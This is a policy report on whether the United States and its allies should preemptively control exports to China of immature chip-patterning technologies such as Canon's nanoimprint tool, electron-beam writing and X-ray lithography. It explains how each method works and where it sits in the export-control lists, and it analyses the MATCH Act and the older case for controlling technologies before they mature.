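# Preemptive Export Controls on Immature Chip-Patterning Technologies: Would They Shut China Out or Push It to Build Its Own?

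## What is a preemptive export control on a chip-patterning technology?

An export control requires companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most export controls cover products that can already be used for the purpose the government fears. A preemptive control restricts a technology before anyone can use it for that purpose, in this case making advanced chips in volume. The technologies considered here are new methods of patterning, the chipmaking step that forms the shapes of a circuit on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The controls would be aimed at China, which cannot buy the machines that pattern today's most advanced chips but might no longer need them if it had one of the newer methods.

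### Patterning, EUV and the chokepoint

In the usual process, a machine called a scanner shines light through a mask carrying the pattern of one layer. Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light* compares it to a cinema projector in reverse, because the lens shrinks the image fourfold onto the wafer. The wafer is coated with a thin layer of resist, which becomes soluble where the light lands. A developer washes the soluble parts away, and the remaining resist serves as a stencil through which the factory etches the silicon or deposits metal. Workers then strip the resist and begin the next layer. One exposure covers a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, and about 91 fields fit on a standard wafer. A complete chip takes 50 to 100 layers, according to Koch and Patel (2025) in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Each layer has to line up with the one beneath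 to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), an accuracy engineers call overlay.

Light with a shorter wavelength draws finer lines. A chip with finer lines holds more transistors and uses less energy per operation, so designers of AI processors want the finest patterning they can get. China makes its advanced chips with immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which send 193-nanometre light through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which they produce by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second with a laser. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. By 2024, all of the most advanced AI chips depended on EUV, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology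 (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines. VerWey puts the price at about $350 million in 2023 and traces the research back to 1981; the first consumer devices with EUV-made chips came out in 2019. ASML makes only about 15 percent of each machine and buys the rest of its 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers, so a rival would have to reproduce that supplier network as well as ASML's own work. An older CSET essay illustrates the difficulty with Nikon and Canon, which have decades of experience in lithography and would earn billions from an EUV machine but do not make one.

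A product like this is a chokepoint because advanced chipmaking needs it and very few firms, all in allied countries, can supply it. In November 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China. Seven years later, the denial still holds China back. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up showed a prototype EUV light source with 15 watts of output, which Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* described as years from viability. But a chokepoint works only if there is no way around it, and several groups are working on ways to pattern fine features without an ASML scanner.

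### Nanoimprint lithography

The alternative closest to use is nanoimprint lithography (NIL), in which a machine presses an engraved quartz mould, called a template, into liquid resist and hardens the resist in that shape. The American firm Molecular Imprints set out to commercialise the method in 2001. Canon bought the firm in 2014 and launched a production tool, the FPA-1200NZ2C, in 2023.

The tool patterns one field at a time. An inkjet head passes over the field once, in about a third of a second, depositing droplets of resist in an arrangement fitted to the circuit. The template then comes down. Gas pressure behind it bulges its centre outwards by some 10 micrometres, so the middle touches first and pushes surplus liquid towards the edges as the rest flattens. In the fraction of a second it takes the liquid to fill the hollows, the machine reads alignment marks through the transparent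 template and moves the parts into line. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist, the template lifts off in less than a tenth of a second, and the wafer moves to the next field. Koch and Patel put the imprint at about 1.3 seconds, plus a tenth for overheads. Each wafer has 91 fields and so takes a little more than two minutes, and they give the maximum as 25 wafers an hour.

A template is harder to make than an optical mask because its pattern must be the same size as the one it prints. An optical mask's features are four times larger than those on the chip, and any flaw on the mask shrinks along with the image. The finest features on a leading photomask measure about 40 nanometres, compared with about 20 on an equivalent template. Writing a template's pattern with an electron beam takes eight hours or more, so the template maker writes one master, imprints and etches copies from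 it, and uses those copies to make the working templates that go into the machine. Canon is aiming for four copies an hour with its replication tool, according to *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a talk by an engineer at its American subsidiary, Canon Nanotechnologies.

Nanoimprint looks very good on paper. Canon's product page, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, lists a minimum linewidth of 14 nanometres. Canon equates this with the "5-nanometre" generation of processors and says better templates could bring it down to 10 nanometres. Koch and Patel, who are sceptics, accept that nanoimprint could match or beat the resolution of EUV. They estimate that a cluster of four imprint units costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner, which works out at a quarter of the cost per wafer, excluding templates. By Canon's figures, nanoimprint also uses about 90 percent less power,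 because it doesn't need to vaporise tin.

Their title nonetheless includes a call to stop saying that it will replace EUV. The first problem is defects. Some are random, where resist fails to fill a hollow or a thin feature collapses. Others repeat, because a particle on the template or a broken feature leaves the same flaw in every field it prints. Resnick reports 32 measurements over five months on a test pattern, with a worst reading of 0.03 defects per square centimetre, and considers this stable enough for mass production of 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and data centres. Memory chips have spare cells and tolerate some faults. A large AI processor nearly fills the 26 by 33 millimetre field, and a full field would have about 0.26 defects per imprinted layer at that worst reading, or two to three over ten layers. Not every defect kills a chip, but this total suggests why a processor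 maker may not accept a defect rate that satisfies a flash maker.

Of the objections, the two sides differ most on template wear. A photomask never touches the wafer and lasts for well over 100,000 wafers. A template makes contact every second or so, and its features tend to snap off, which spoils the pattern and creates a loose particle. Koch and Patel, relying on customers who have tried the machine, put a template's life at about 50 wafers. Resnick puts it at 80 lots, or about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. Part of this fortyfold gap may come from different definitions of "worn out". Resnick's slide pairs the 80 lots with a rise in defect density of 0.1. If that is per square centimetre, like the slide's other figures, a template near the end of its life would add almost one defect to every full-field processor, so a maker of such chips would discard it much sooner.

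If the 50-wafer figure is right, inspection becomes close to impossible, because a template would last two hours, about as long as it takes to inspect one. Koch and Patel calculate that a factory checking every template would need one inspection machine for each imprint unit, and that equipping a single modern plant would take roughly a year of the world's output of these machines. Resnick concedes much of the technical problem, acknowledging that electron-beam inspection has enough resolution but is too slow, and that optical inspection, though fast enough, lacks the resolution.

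Overlay is nearer to a solution. Canon guarantees an overlay error of 4 nanometres or less. Resnick shows tests that averaged 2.4 and 2.2 nanometres in the two directions, though the chart's label suggests that they date from December 2021. In *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing*, Shudo, Torii and colleagues (2024) calculate that the critical layers of DRAM, the working memory of computers, will need 2.1 to 2.8 nanometres once half the spacing between lines falls to 14 nanometres. Canon's test results would just meet that requirement, but the 4 nanometres it guarantees would not. Koch and Patel argue that the error is about four times too large for leading-edge chips because Canon's machine reads marks only at the corners of each field, while an ASML scanner reads ten times as many across the wafer. They think Canon could fix this, though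 it might need a new architecture.

Throughput matters less. Four units together process 100 wafers an hour, against an advertised 220 for EUV, but a buyer could make up the difference by buying more machines at the lower price. However, *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon* (van Gerven, 2025) notes that ASML aims to reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour within a few years. The rest of that article summarises the SemiAnalysis findings, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

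The 50-wafer figure comes from unnamed customers and Canon's figures come from the seller, so both call for some caution. But the memory makers Kioxia and Micron have complained publicly at industry conferences about defects and about the cost and life of templates, even though they would gain from a cheaper rival to EUV. Resnick also says defectivity will decide how nanoimprint gets used. The two sides disagree about how fast Canon can bring defects down, and neither claims that Canon has done so for advanced processors.

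The commercial position in late 2026 fits that reading. Canon (2026) says in its integrated report that several chipmakers are still evaluating the tool and that Kioxia is using it to verify mass production. In its plan for the decade, Canon (2026) expects nanoimprint to contribute to its growth in 2029 and 2030. Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), which makes templates, announced one with 10-nanometre lines in December 2025 and plans to begin mass production in 2027. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that no foundry (a factory that makes chips for other firms) had committed to using nanoimprint in volume. Samsung and SK hynix, whose memory chips would be a natural first market, plan instead to adopt the next generation of EUV machines for DRAM by 2028, according to TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026).

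All of these objections compare nanoimprint with EUV, but a Chinese chipmaker cannot choose EUV, so it would compare nanoimprint with repeated exposures on an immersion scanner. DNP markets its template partly to chipmakers without EUV, as a replacement for part of the EUV process, according to its release as carried by SpaceDaily. Koch and Patel, despite their doubts, think the Chinese foundry SMIC or a company tied to Huawei might find the machine worth trying. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, reports that China also has its own nanoimprint toolmaker, Prinano, whose technology has so far been used in optical chips, and that its value for anything else is debated.

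### The less developed routes

Direct electron-beam writing needs no mask. Magnets or electric fields steer a narrow beam of electrons across the resist, drawing the circuit feature by feature. The method is precise and flexible but very slow. Mask shops use electron-beam writers every day, and firms such as Germany's Vistec sell them for photonics and specialist chips, according to AZoNano's *Vistec Showcases Momentum in E-Beam Lithography for Photonics and Advanced Semiconductor Applications* (2026). Mass production would require a machine that runs many beams at once. A Russian start-up says its multi-cathode design could cut the time per wafer from two weeks to five minutes. It has built and tested the cathode array, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*, but the full machine does not exist, and a prototype is not due for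 three years.

Hydrogen depassivation lithography, a slower relative of electron-beam writing, could matter as a way to make templates for nanoimprint. A fine probe removes single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and the bare spots become the pattern. Owen, Fowler and Moheimani (2025) write in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* that Zyvex Labs in Texas has used the technique to show that a template with 6-nanometre lines is possible. The process would still have to become several orders of magnitude faster.

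X-ray lithography has already failed once. In the 1980s IBM and the Japanese telephone company NTT tried to print chips by placing a mask close to the wafer and shining X-rays through it. According to VerWey, both gave up when they could not solve the problems of making masks. The current revival starts with the light source, a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets of alternating polarity. The electrons swing from side to side and emit light, which gathers them into bunches. The electrons in each bunch then radiate in step, so the bunch's output grows with the square of the number of electrons in it. Engineers can tune the wavelength, in theory to 6 nanometres or less, by changing the beam's energy or the magnets' spacing. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *马斯克，要颠覆EUV光刻机？* (2026), names the accelerator's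 size, cost and stability in production as the main obstacles.

Two American start-ups plan to use accelerators in different ways. xLight, chaired by the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, was raising $350 million in June 2026 for an accelerator-driven EUV source (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*). It wants to supply light to a factory like a utility and is seeking a deal with ASML (Liang, 2026, *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*). Its product would feed EUV scanners, so a buyer would still need the mirrors, stages and masks. Inversion Semiconductor wants to build a new platform that uses shorter wavelengths (Li, 2026, *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*). It has raised half a million dollars in early funding and shares a $750,000 government award with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its laser is about 30 metres long, and the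 founders say even a test machine is several years away, according to the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (2026, *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML*).

Atom-beam lithography replaces light with neutral atoms, typically helium, which pass through openings in a mask and transfer energy to the resist where they land. The atoms carry no charge, so they do not repel one another as electrons do, and their wavelength is so short that the beam hardly spreads at the edge of an opening. In principle, the method could pattern features far smaller than EUV can. But it is still at the laboratory stage, and a production tool would need a bright enough beam, a mask full of nanometre holes and a resist that responds to the atoms, all of which are hard to achieve.

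Self-assembling polymers form patterns chemically. Each molecule joins two chains that repel each other. When an engineer heats a film of these molecules, the unlike chains separate into regular stripes or dots, spaced according to the length of the chains. Another tool must first print a coarser pattern underneath to guide them into position. The engineer then etches away one material and uses the other as a stencil. The method works well for repetitive layouts but has trouble with irregular ones. Chipmakers have studied it mainly as a supplement to scanners, using it to multiply or smooth lines that a scanner has already drawn. A good supplement might still be very useful to a country limited to DUV scanners.

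### How an export control works

Most export controls require the exporter to apply for a licence rather than banning exports outright. Officials can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse it, and for the most sensitive cases they announce in advance that they will normally refuse. Different things can trigger the licence requirement, and one is the product itself. The United States keeps a list of controlled goods in which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and a technical description, often with numerical thresholds. For a patterning tool, the thresholds cover properties such as resolution and overlay, but not defects or template life, so a tool's specifications can make it subject to control before any factory can use it profitably. Koch and Patel conclude that Canon's tool is in this position under American rules.

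Another trigger is the buyer. A government names particular companies or institutes, and exporters need a licence to supply them even with ordinary goods. A third is the end use. Exporters need a licence even for an unlisted product if they know the customer will use it for military purposes or advanced chip production, for example. The CSET essay proposed combining strict restrictions on chipmaking equipment by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan with chip sales to most Chinese customers, subject to narrow limits on some users, such as the Chinese government, and some uses, such as surveillance. It argued that a lasting dependence on imported chips gives the exporting countries leverage over who gets them. A licence requirement on a tool is a countrywide control when it applies to every buyer in a country, and it spares officials from having to find out which buyer is behind each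 shell company.

A country's laws normally apply only within its borders, and the important toolmakers are Dutch and Japanese. The United States therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends its controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology. This could matter for nanoimprint because, according to Canon's *Nanoimprint Lithography*, Canon developed its alignment system with its US subsidiary. Controls also cover sharing technical knowledge within the United States. If a laboratory in Texas shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff, US law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

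### Denying a tool that hardly anyone uses

A government that denies a tool to another country hopes for foreclosure, meaning that the target country fails to acquire the capability because it cannot get the machines, parts and knowledge. The danger is the spurring effect, which is the extra development that the control causes in the target country. A chipmaker that can buy abroad has little reason to support a worse domestic machine while it matures. If the control cuts off imports, the domestic toolmaker gains a captive customer and very likely a subsidy.

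With a mature tool, both effects act on a technology that already has known uses and buyers. When the Dutch government held back the EUV machine in 2019, chipmakers elsewhere were starting to use EUV in mass production, so officials knew what China would lose. ASML also had about two years of orders from other customers, so a lost sale did not leave a machine unsold.

Nobody can tell whether an immature tool will ever make advanced chips, and if it does not, the control has denied China nothing of value. The toolmaker has only a few customers, and each also helps develop the tool, because only long runs of real wafers reveal how templates wear and where defects come from. Blocking sales to one of them may therefore slow the technology for everyone. Canon has admitted that it would have to persuade chipmakers whose processes are already built around EUV (Fortune, 2024). A Chinese firm without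 EUV needs less persuading, which makes it an attractive early customer but also the one that worries governments. The advantage of an early control is that Chinese factories have no machines yet to study, copy or keep running with smuggled parts.

Suppose that denying China a tool early would delay its ability to make advanced chips by D years if China did not respond, and that the extra effort the denial provokes shortens that delay by S years. The control delays China only if D is larger than S. For an immature technology, D also depends on whether the technology succeeds. If it fails, D is zero, but the toolmaker has still lost sales and Chinese engineers may still have learned skills they can apply elsewhere. Even if D is larger than S, the remaining delay has to be worth the harm to toolmakers, relations among the allies and research.

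## Which young patterning tools are already controlled?

Most young patterning tools are already controlled, at least on paper. American law requires a licence to send China a nanoimprint machine that prints fine features, a precise electron-beam writer or an X-ray scanner. Only a few of the least developed techniques have no entry on the control list. For the tools on the list, a new control would change how officials decide on licence applications and whose exports they oversee.

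### Nanoimprint on the control list

The American control list has an entry for nanoimprint, although press reports about Canon's machine have sometimes said that export rules do not explicitly cover the technology. ECCN 3B001 covers equipment for making semiconductors, and its paragraph f.2 covers imprint equipment that can produce features of 45 nanometres or less. Examples in a note include nanoimprint tools and "step and flash" tools, the name Molecular Imprints used for its process. Canon advertises features of 14 nanometres for its machine, which is well within the controlled range.

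The licence requirement appears in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. Paragraph f.2 falls under "NS Column 2" of the department's country chart, so exporters need a licence on national security grounds for every country marked in that column, which includes China but not Japan. The requirement covers every Chinese buyer but does not oblige officials to refuse. A separate end-use rule from October 2022 makes refusal the norm for goods going to Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips. Those chips include flash memory with 128 layers or more, so the rule covers the kind of customer for whom nanoimprint is closest to ready.

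The imprint entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods and then write them into their own laws. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) revised 22 American entries, including 3B001, to match the members' decisions. Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Russia are also members. The common list determines which goods need a licence, but each government decides whether to grant one.

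The imprint entry is also older than Canon's production tool. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, a distributor's copy of the US list from before the October 2023 overhaul, already has the 45-nanometre wording. Its paragraph on optical scanners has the same limit, but exporters had to calculate a scanner's resolution by multiplying its wavelength by a constant, K, and dividing by the numerical aperture of its lens. K was then 0.35. For an immersion scanner with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, this gives 50 nanometres, so the entry did not cover that scanner. The current text sets K at 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres and brings the same scanner under the limit, subject to a further test of overlay. For some years, the list therefore covered nanoimprint machines, which no chipmaker used in volume, but not the immersion scanners that China later used to make its advanced chips.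 Nanoimprint has been under a mild preemptive control all along.

### What the December 2024 rule added

The 2024 rule began sorting imprint tools by overlay as well. New entry 3B001.f.5 covers imprint equipment with an overlay better than 1.5 nanometres. Exports of this equipment need a licence if they are going to Macau or to "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Another new entry, 3B993.f.2, covers imprint equipment with an overlay between 1.5 and 4.0 nanometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the machines in both entries can produce advanced chips, but it considers that those in 3B993 also have legitimate uses in older chips. It therefore requires a licence for 3B993 equipment only for certain buyers and end uses, rather than for whole countries.

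The overlay Canon guarantees is exactly at the outer limit of 3B993.f.2. Its better test results fall in the same band, as does the accuracy that coming generations of DRAM will need. Koch and Patel's estimate for leading-edge chips implies a target of around 1 nanometre, which would put a machine in f.5. The 1.5-nanometre line therefore separates memory from leading processors fairly well. f.5 is also fully preemptive, because it covers a machine more accurate than any Canon has shown. None of these entries has a criterion for defects, which are the main obstacle to using nanoimprint for processors.

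An American exporter gains little from the lighter treatment in 3B993, because a machine like Canon's also meets the 45-nanometre test in f.2 and so needs a licence for export to anywhere in China, regardless of its overlay accuracy.

For machines made outside the United States, the rule relies on two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers listed equipment going to any buyer in China. It includes f.1 (optical and X-ray scanners) and f.5, but not f.2. A summary by the law firm Blank Rome, *BIS Issues Significant New Round of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), gives the same list. The other version applies when a party to the deal is marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, the US government's blacklist of foreign firms. Companies receive that mark for supporting or potentially supporting China's production of advanced chips. This version includes f.2, along with electron-beam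 writers, imprint templates and everything in 3B993.

Both versions require a link to American technology, but almost any modern machine has one. A single chip in the machine made with American equipment is enough, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that every chip is made with such equipment.

But neither version normally covers a machine that Canon ships from Japan. The rule exempts exports from a list of countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the grounds that their governments belong to the multilateral regimes and can control the equipment themselves. The absence of f.2 from the countrywide version therefore makes no difference to Canon's direct shipments from Japan. Canon would, however, need an American licence to ship a machine from a warehouse in Malaysia to a Footnote 5 company if the machine counted as 3B993, supposedly the lighter entry, but not if it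 counted as 3B001.f.2.

Later changes have left this structure in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified the rule in January 2025. Base's *ECCN 3B993*, a private copy of the list, still includes the entry, and its heading now also covers specially designed components and accessories.

### Japan's list and Canon's reading of it

Whether Canon can sell to China therefore depends mainly on the Japanese government. As a Wassenaar member, Japan includes the group's shared entries for imprint and electron-beam tools in its own regulations. In July 2023 it added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, for which exporters need an individual licence unless the destination is one of 42 friendly countries and territories. The lithography items it added covered immersion scanners and EUV-related equipment. Nanoimprint was already on the earlier list and was not among the additions,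 which may explain the reports that it is not covered.

Canon's chairman and chief executive, Fujio Mitarai, told Bloomberg in November 2023 that he understood exports of anything beyond 14-nanometre technology to be banned, and so did not think Canon could sell the machine to China. The imprint entry requires a licence rather than banning exports, and its threshold is 45 nanometres. Mitarai's figure is closer to the American definition of an advanced processor, which starts at the "16/14-nanometre" generation. He may still be right that Canon cannot sell to China's leading chipmakers, but Japanese officials could approve a sale to a Chinese maker of optical parts or older memory without changing any rule.

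### Electron beams, X-rays and the techniques with no entry

Direct electron-beam writers are controlled under 3B001.f.4 if they steer a focused beam and either the beam is no wider than 15 nanometres or the overlay error is below 27 nanometres. The rule has no threshold for throughput, so a laboratory machine that takes days to write one wafer needs the same licence as a multi-beam machine that could make advanced chips in volume.

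X-ray exposure tools are controlled most strictly. Paragraph f.1 covers any scanner or step-and-repeat machine that uses optical or X-ray methods with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, and it sets no minimum for resolution or overlay at those wavelengths. If Inversion Semiconductor builds a test machine of this kind, exporting it to China will require a licence from the first day, and the countrywide foreign direct product rule will apply to foreign copies that have the required American link. An X-ray scanner that does not yet exist is therefore controlled more tightly than a nanoimprint machine already on sale. xLight's light source could fall under the same paragraph, because 3B001 also covers components specially designed for the equipment it lists.

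Paragraph 3B001.i covers imprint templates designed for chips in entry 3A001, but the main entry for AI processors is 3A090. On a plain reading, a template for an AI processor falls outside the paragraph unless the processor also meets a description in 3A001. Officials might close this gap by treating the template as a specially designed accessory of the imprint machine. The gap matters because a factory would have to keep replacing templates, every 50 wafers by Koch and Patel's figure, so a government could cut off the supply even after a machine had reached China.

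No entry describes atom-beam lithography, hydrogen depassivation lithography or self-assembly. Atom-beam lithography does not use light, X-rays or electrons. The nearest paragraph, 3B001.r, mentions neutral particles, but only for reshaping patterns that an EUV machine has already printed. Hydrogen depassivation lithography uses a probe held close to the surface, whereas the paragraphs on electron-beam writers and mask-making tools cover only machines that deflect a focused beam. Self-assembly needs little more than coating and heating equipment, which the list covers only when it is designed for EUV resist. The specialized part of self-assembly is the polymer, so a control on machines would miss most of the technology.

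| Technique | US entry | What brings a tool under it | Licence for every buyer in China? | Countrywide foreign direct product rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint | 3B001.f.2 | Features of 45 nm or less | Yes | No |
| Nanoimprint | 3B001.f.5 | Overlay better than 1.5 nm | Yes | Yes |
| Nanoimprint | 3B993.f.2 | Overlay above 1.5 and up to 4.0 nm | No | No |
| Imprint templates | 3B001.i | Designed for chips in 3A001 | Yes | No |
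| Direct electron-beam writing | 3B001.f.4 | Beam of 15 nm or less, or overlay error below 27 nm | Yes | No |
| X-ray scanners and steppers | 3B001.f.1 | Wavelength below 193 nm | Yes | Yes |
| Atom beams, hydrogen depassivation, self-assembly | None | – | No | No |

### Section 1758, the procedure for emerging technologies

The United States has a legal procedure for adding technologies like these to its export controls. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to run a continuing process in which the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and other agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies". A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and existing controls do not cover it. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and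 how effectively a control would limit its spread abroad. They must also allow public comment.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China. The State Department then proposes the control to the multilateral regimes. If they have not adopted it after three years, American officials may decide whether to keep the control unilaterally. The procedure has already produced one control related to patterning. In October 2020, after the Wassenaar members had agreed on it, the Commerce Department restricted software for designing EUV masks.

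Section 1758 requires officials to consider how effective a control would be, which comes close to comparing D, the delay the control causes, with S, the part of that delay China's response wins back. But the law does not explicitly mention that a control could spur China to build its own tools, and it requires officials to consider harm to innovation only in the United States. Nanoimprint's leading toolmaker is Japanese, so its losses would count for little. Most nanoimprint and X-ray machines would not qualify as emerging technologies under Section 1758 anyway, because the control list already covers them. The Section 1758 procedure is better suited to atom beams, hydrogen depassivation and self-assembly.

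Officials can also avoid these tests. In the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on its general powers under the same Act and on a provision that lets it act without first asking for comments. Companies had to comply with the new imprint entries by 31 December 2024, a month before comments on them were due.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is a bill that Representative Baumgartner and ten co-sponsors introduced on 2 April. It would replace the current mix of requirements with countrywide controls and a policy of denial for "covered" chipmaking equipment. The denial would extend to servicing, which the bill defines to include installation, training and process adjustments. These services matter a great deal for a young tool because its maker has to work alongside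 the customer to get it running.

Equipment is generally covered if no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any others the Secretary of State designates. For a mature product, this works as a test of foreign availability. If a Chinese firm already makes thousands of comparable etching machines, denying China the foreign version achieves little, and the test excludes that type of machine.

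An immature tool passes the test automatically. Nobody makes nanoimprint machines for advanced chips in high volume, so no Chinese firm does either. If the Chinese toolmaker Prinano had a better machine than Canon's but had sold only five, Canon's machine would still be covered, even though China would lose nothing by being denied it. The test is hard to apply to atom beams because there is no market leader and no product on sale to compare with. The bill also fixes the comparison at the date of enactment, so on its plain wording later Chinese success would not remove a tool from the list, despite the annual reviews the bill requires.

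The general test would hardly matter for most of the tools discussed here, because the bill also sets a minimum list. It presumes that everything in 3B001, 3B002 (test and inspection equipment) and 3B993 is covered unless officials decide otherwise. It also includes, without that exception, all chipmaking equipment that needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern" when the Act passes. Nanoimprint machines under f.2, electron-beam writers under f.4 and X-ray scanners under f.1 already need one for China, so officials would have no obvious power to exempt them. Read literally, the phrase could cover nearly all chipmaking equipment under American jurisdiction, because almost any such export to Cuba needs a licence. That would make the presumption about 3B001 pointless, so officials would probably read the phrase more narrowly, but the wording could still cause disputes over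 techniques that have no entry.

The bill exempts existing factories in China that remain foreign-owned. Samsung's flash memory plant in Xi'an, for instance, could still receive a nanoimprint machine.

The bill would affect Canon mainly through its provisions on allies. American officials would have 150 days to persuade supplier countries to adopt countrywide controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If Japan did not adopt them, the United States would have to extend its own controls to Japanese equipment, which allied governments have reason to resist. The bill would let Washington claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine with any controlled American content, or with a chip presumed to come from American technology. This would end the exemption under which Japanese law now governs Canon's exports.

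Chinese toolmakers would face even tighter controls. The bill treats any facility of a Chinese developer of chipmaking equipment as a "covered facility", and officials would refuse licences to supply it with any item under American jurisdiction, including ordinary parts. Prinano could then lose foreign components as well as the chance to study a foreign machine. The same rule would apply to organisations that have joint research agreements with such firms.

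The Act would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in December 2026, it would run until December 2031, covering 2029 and 2030, when Canon expects nanoimprint to contribute to its growth. X-ray and atom-beam tools may well not be ready by then, in which case the Act's ban on them would expire before anyone could buy them, although the older licence requirement for X-ray scanners would continue.

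The bill has moved forward as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to add three export-control measures to the Act. The House passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-October, the Senate's text was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

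On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last needed to attach the MATCH Act and two AI chip bills to the defense bill. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal adds that congressional leaders expected to release the full package within days.

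According to Faisal, the negotiators have softened the Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of facing an outright ban. The 150-day period for allies remains. The public reports do not mention nanoimprint, and until Congress releases the text it is uncertain whether the high-volume test and the minimum list have survived. If they have, the main change for nanoimprint will be that Japanese officials, who can now grant licences, will come under American pressure to refuse them.

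## What is the case for acting before a tool matures?

The case for early control has four parts. A government cannot take back machines or skills once Chinese firms have them. Toolmakers improve their machines by working in customers' factories, so Chinese engineers learn alongside the toolmaker's own with every sale to China. Toolmakers lose the least revenue if a restriction begins while they still earn little from China. If one of the new methods worked, China could use it to make advanced chips without EUV, which would weaken the existing ban on EUV machines.

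Hardly anyone has made this whole argument about immature patterning. Khan (2021) comes closest in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a long CSET policy brief that covers the point in two sentences. Khan recommends that the United States, Japan, Germany, Sweden and Austria keep controlling nanoimprint, which then had only niche uses in chipmaking, because future innovations could make it suitable for high-volume production.

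More recent advocates write about immersion DUV scanners or chipmaking tools in general. Two of them, McGuire (2025) in *Protecting the Foundation* and Ball (2025) in *Export Control Loopholes*, testified at the same House hearing on 20 November 2025. McGuire is a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Ball had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Neither discussed nanoimprint, but two of McGuire's proposals would affect it. He wants countrywide denial for every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size Canon's machine prints on. He wants the same for lithography tools in 3B993, the entry that now restricts mid-accuracy imprint machines only for certain buyers and uses.

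*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) and *The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) make similar proposals, though only for immersion scanners. All this evidence bears on the four premises, but most of it concerns tools that already work.

### The Bucy report and Collingridge's dilemma

The idea that governments should guard knowledge more closely than goods dates from the Cold War. A Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, studied American exports to communist countries. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report. The task force's subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices agreed that officials should worry most about design and manufacturing know-how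 and much less about finished products.

Bucy's task force ranked 17 ways of passing technology to another country. The turnkey factory, where the seller builds a complete plant and hands it over ready to run, came first, and the trade exhibit came last. Processing equipment sold with know-how ranked sixth, and the same equipment without it ranked eleventh. The task force also singled out "keystone" equipment, meaning a machine that completes a production line when the buyer can easily get the rest. It expected a country with outside teachers to advance fastest and one with good laboratories but no imported technology to advance more slowly, so on this view a control slows the target country without stopping it.

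The task force distinguished between two kinds of technical lead. An evolutionary lead consists of many small improvements, and it shrinks whatever officials do, because knowledge spreads and the follower does not have to rediscover everything. For these leads, the task force said officials should compare what a buyer would gain from a sale with what it would soon have anyway. A revolutionary lead comes from a new concept, and the task force said officials should block exports of its key elements. Such a lead is easier to protect because few people know how to use the new method, those who do recognise its value, and a foreign buyer may have no experience in the field.

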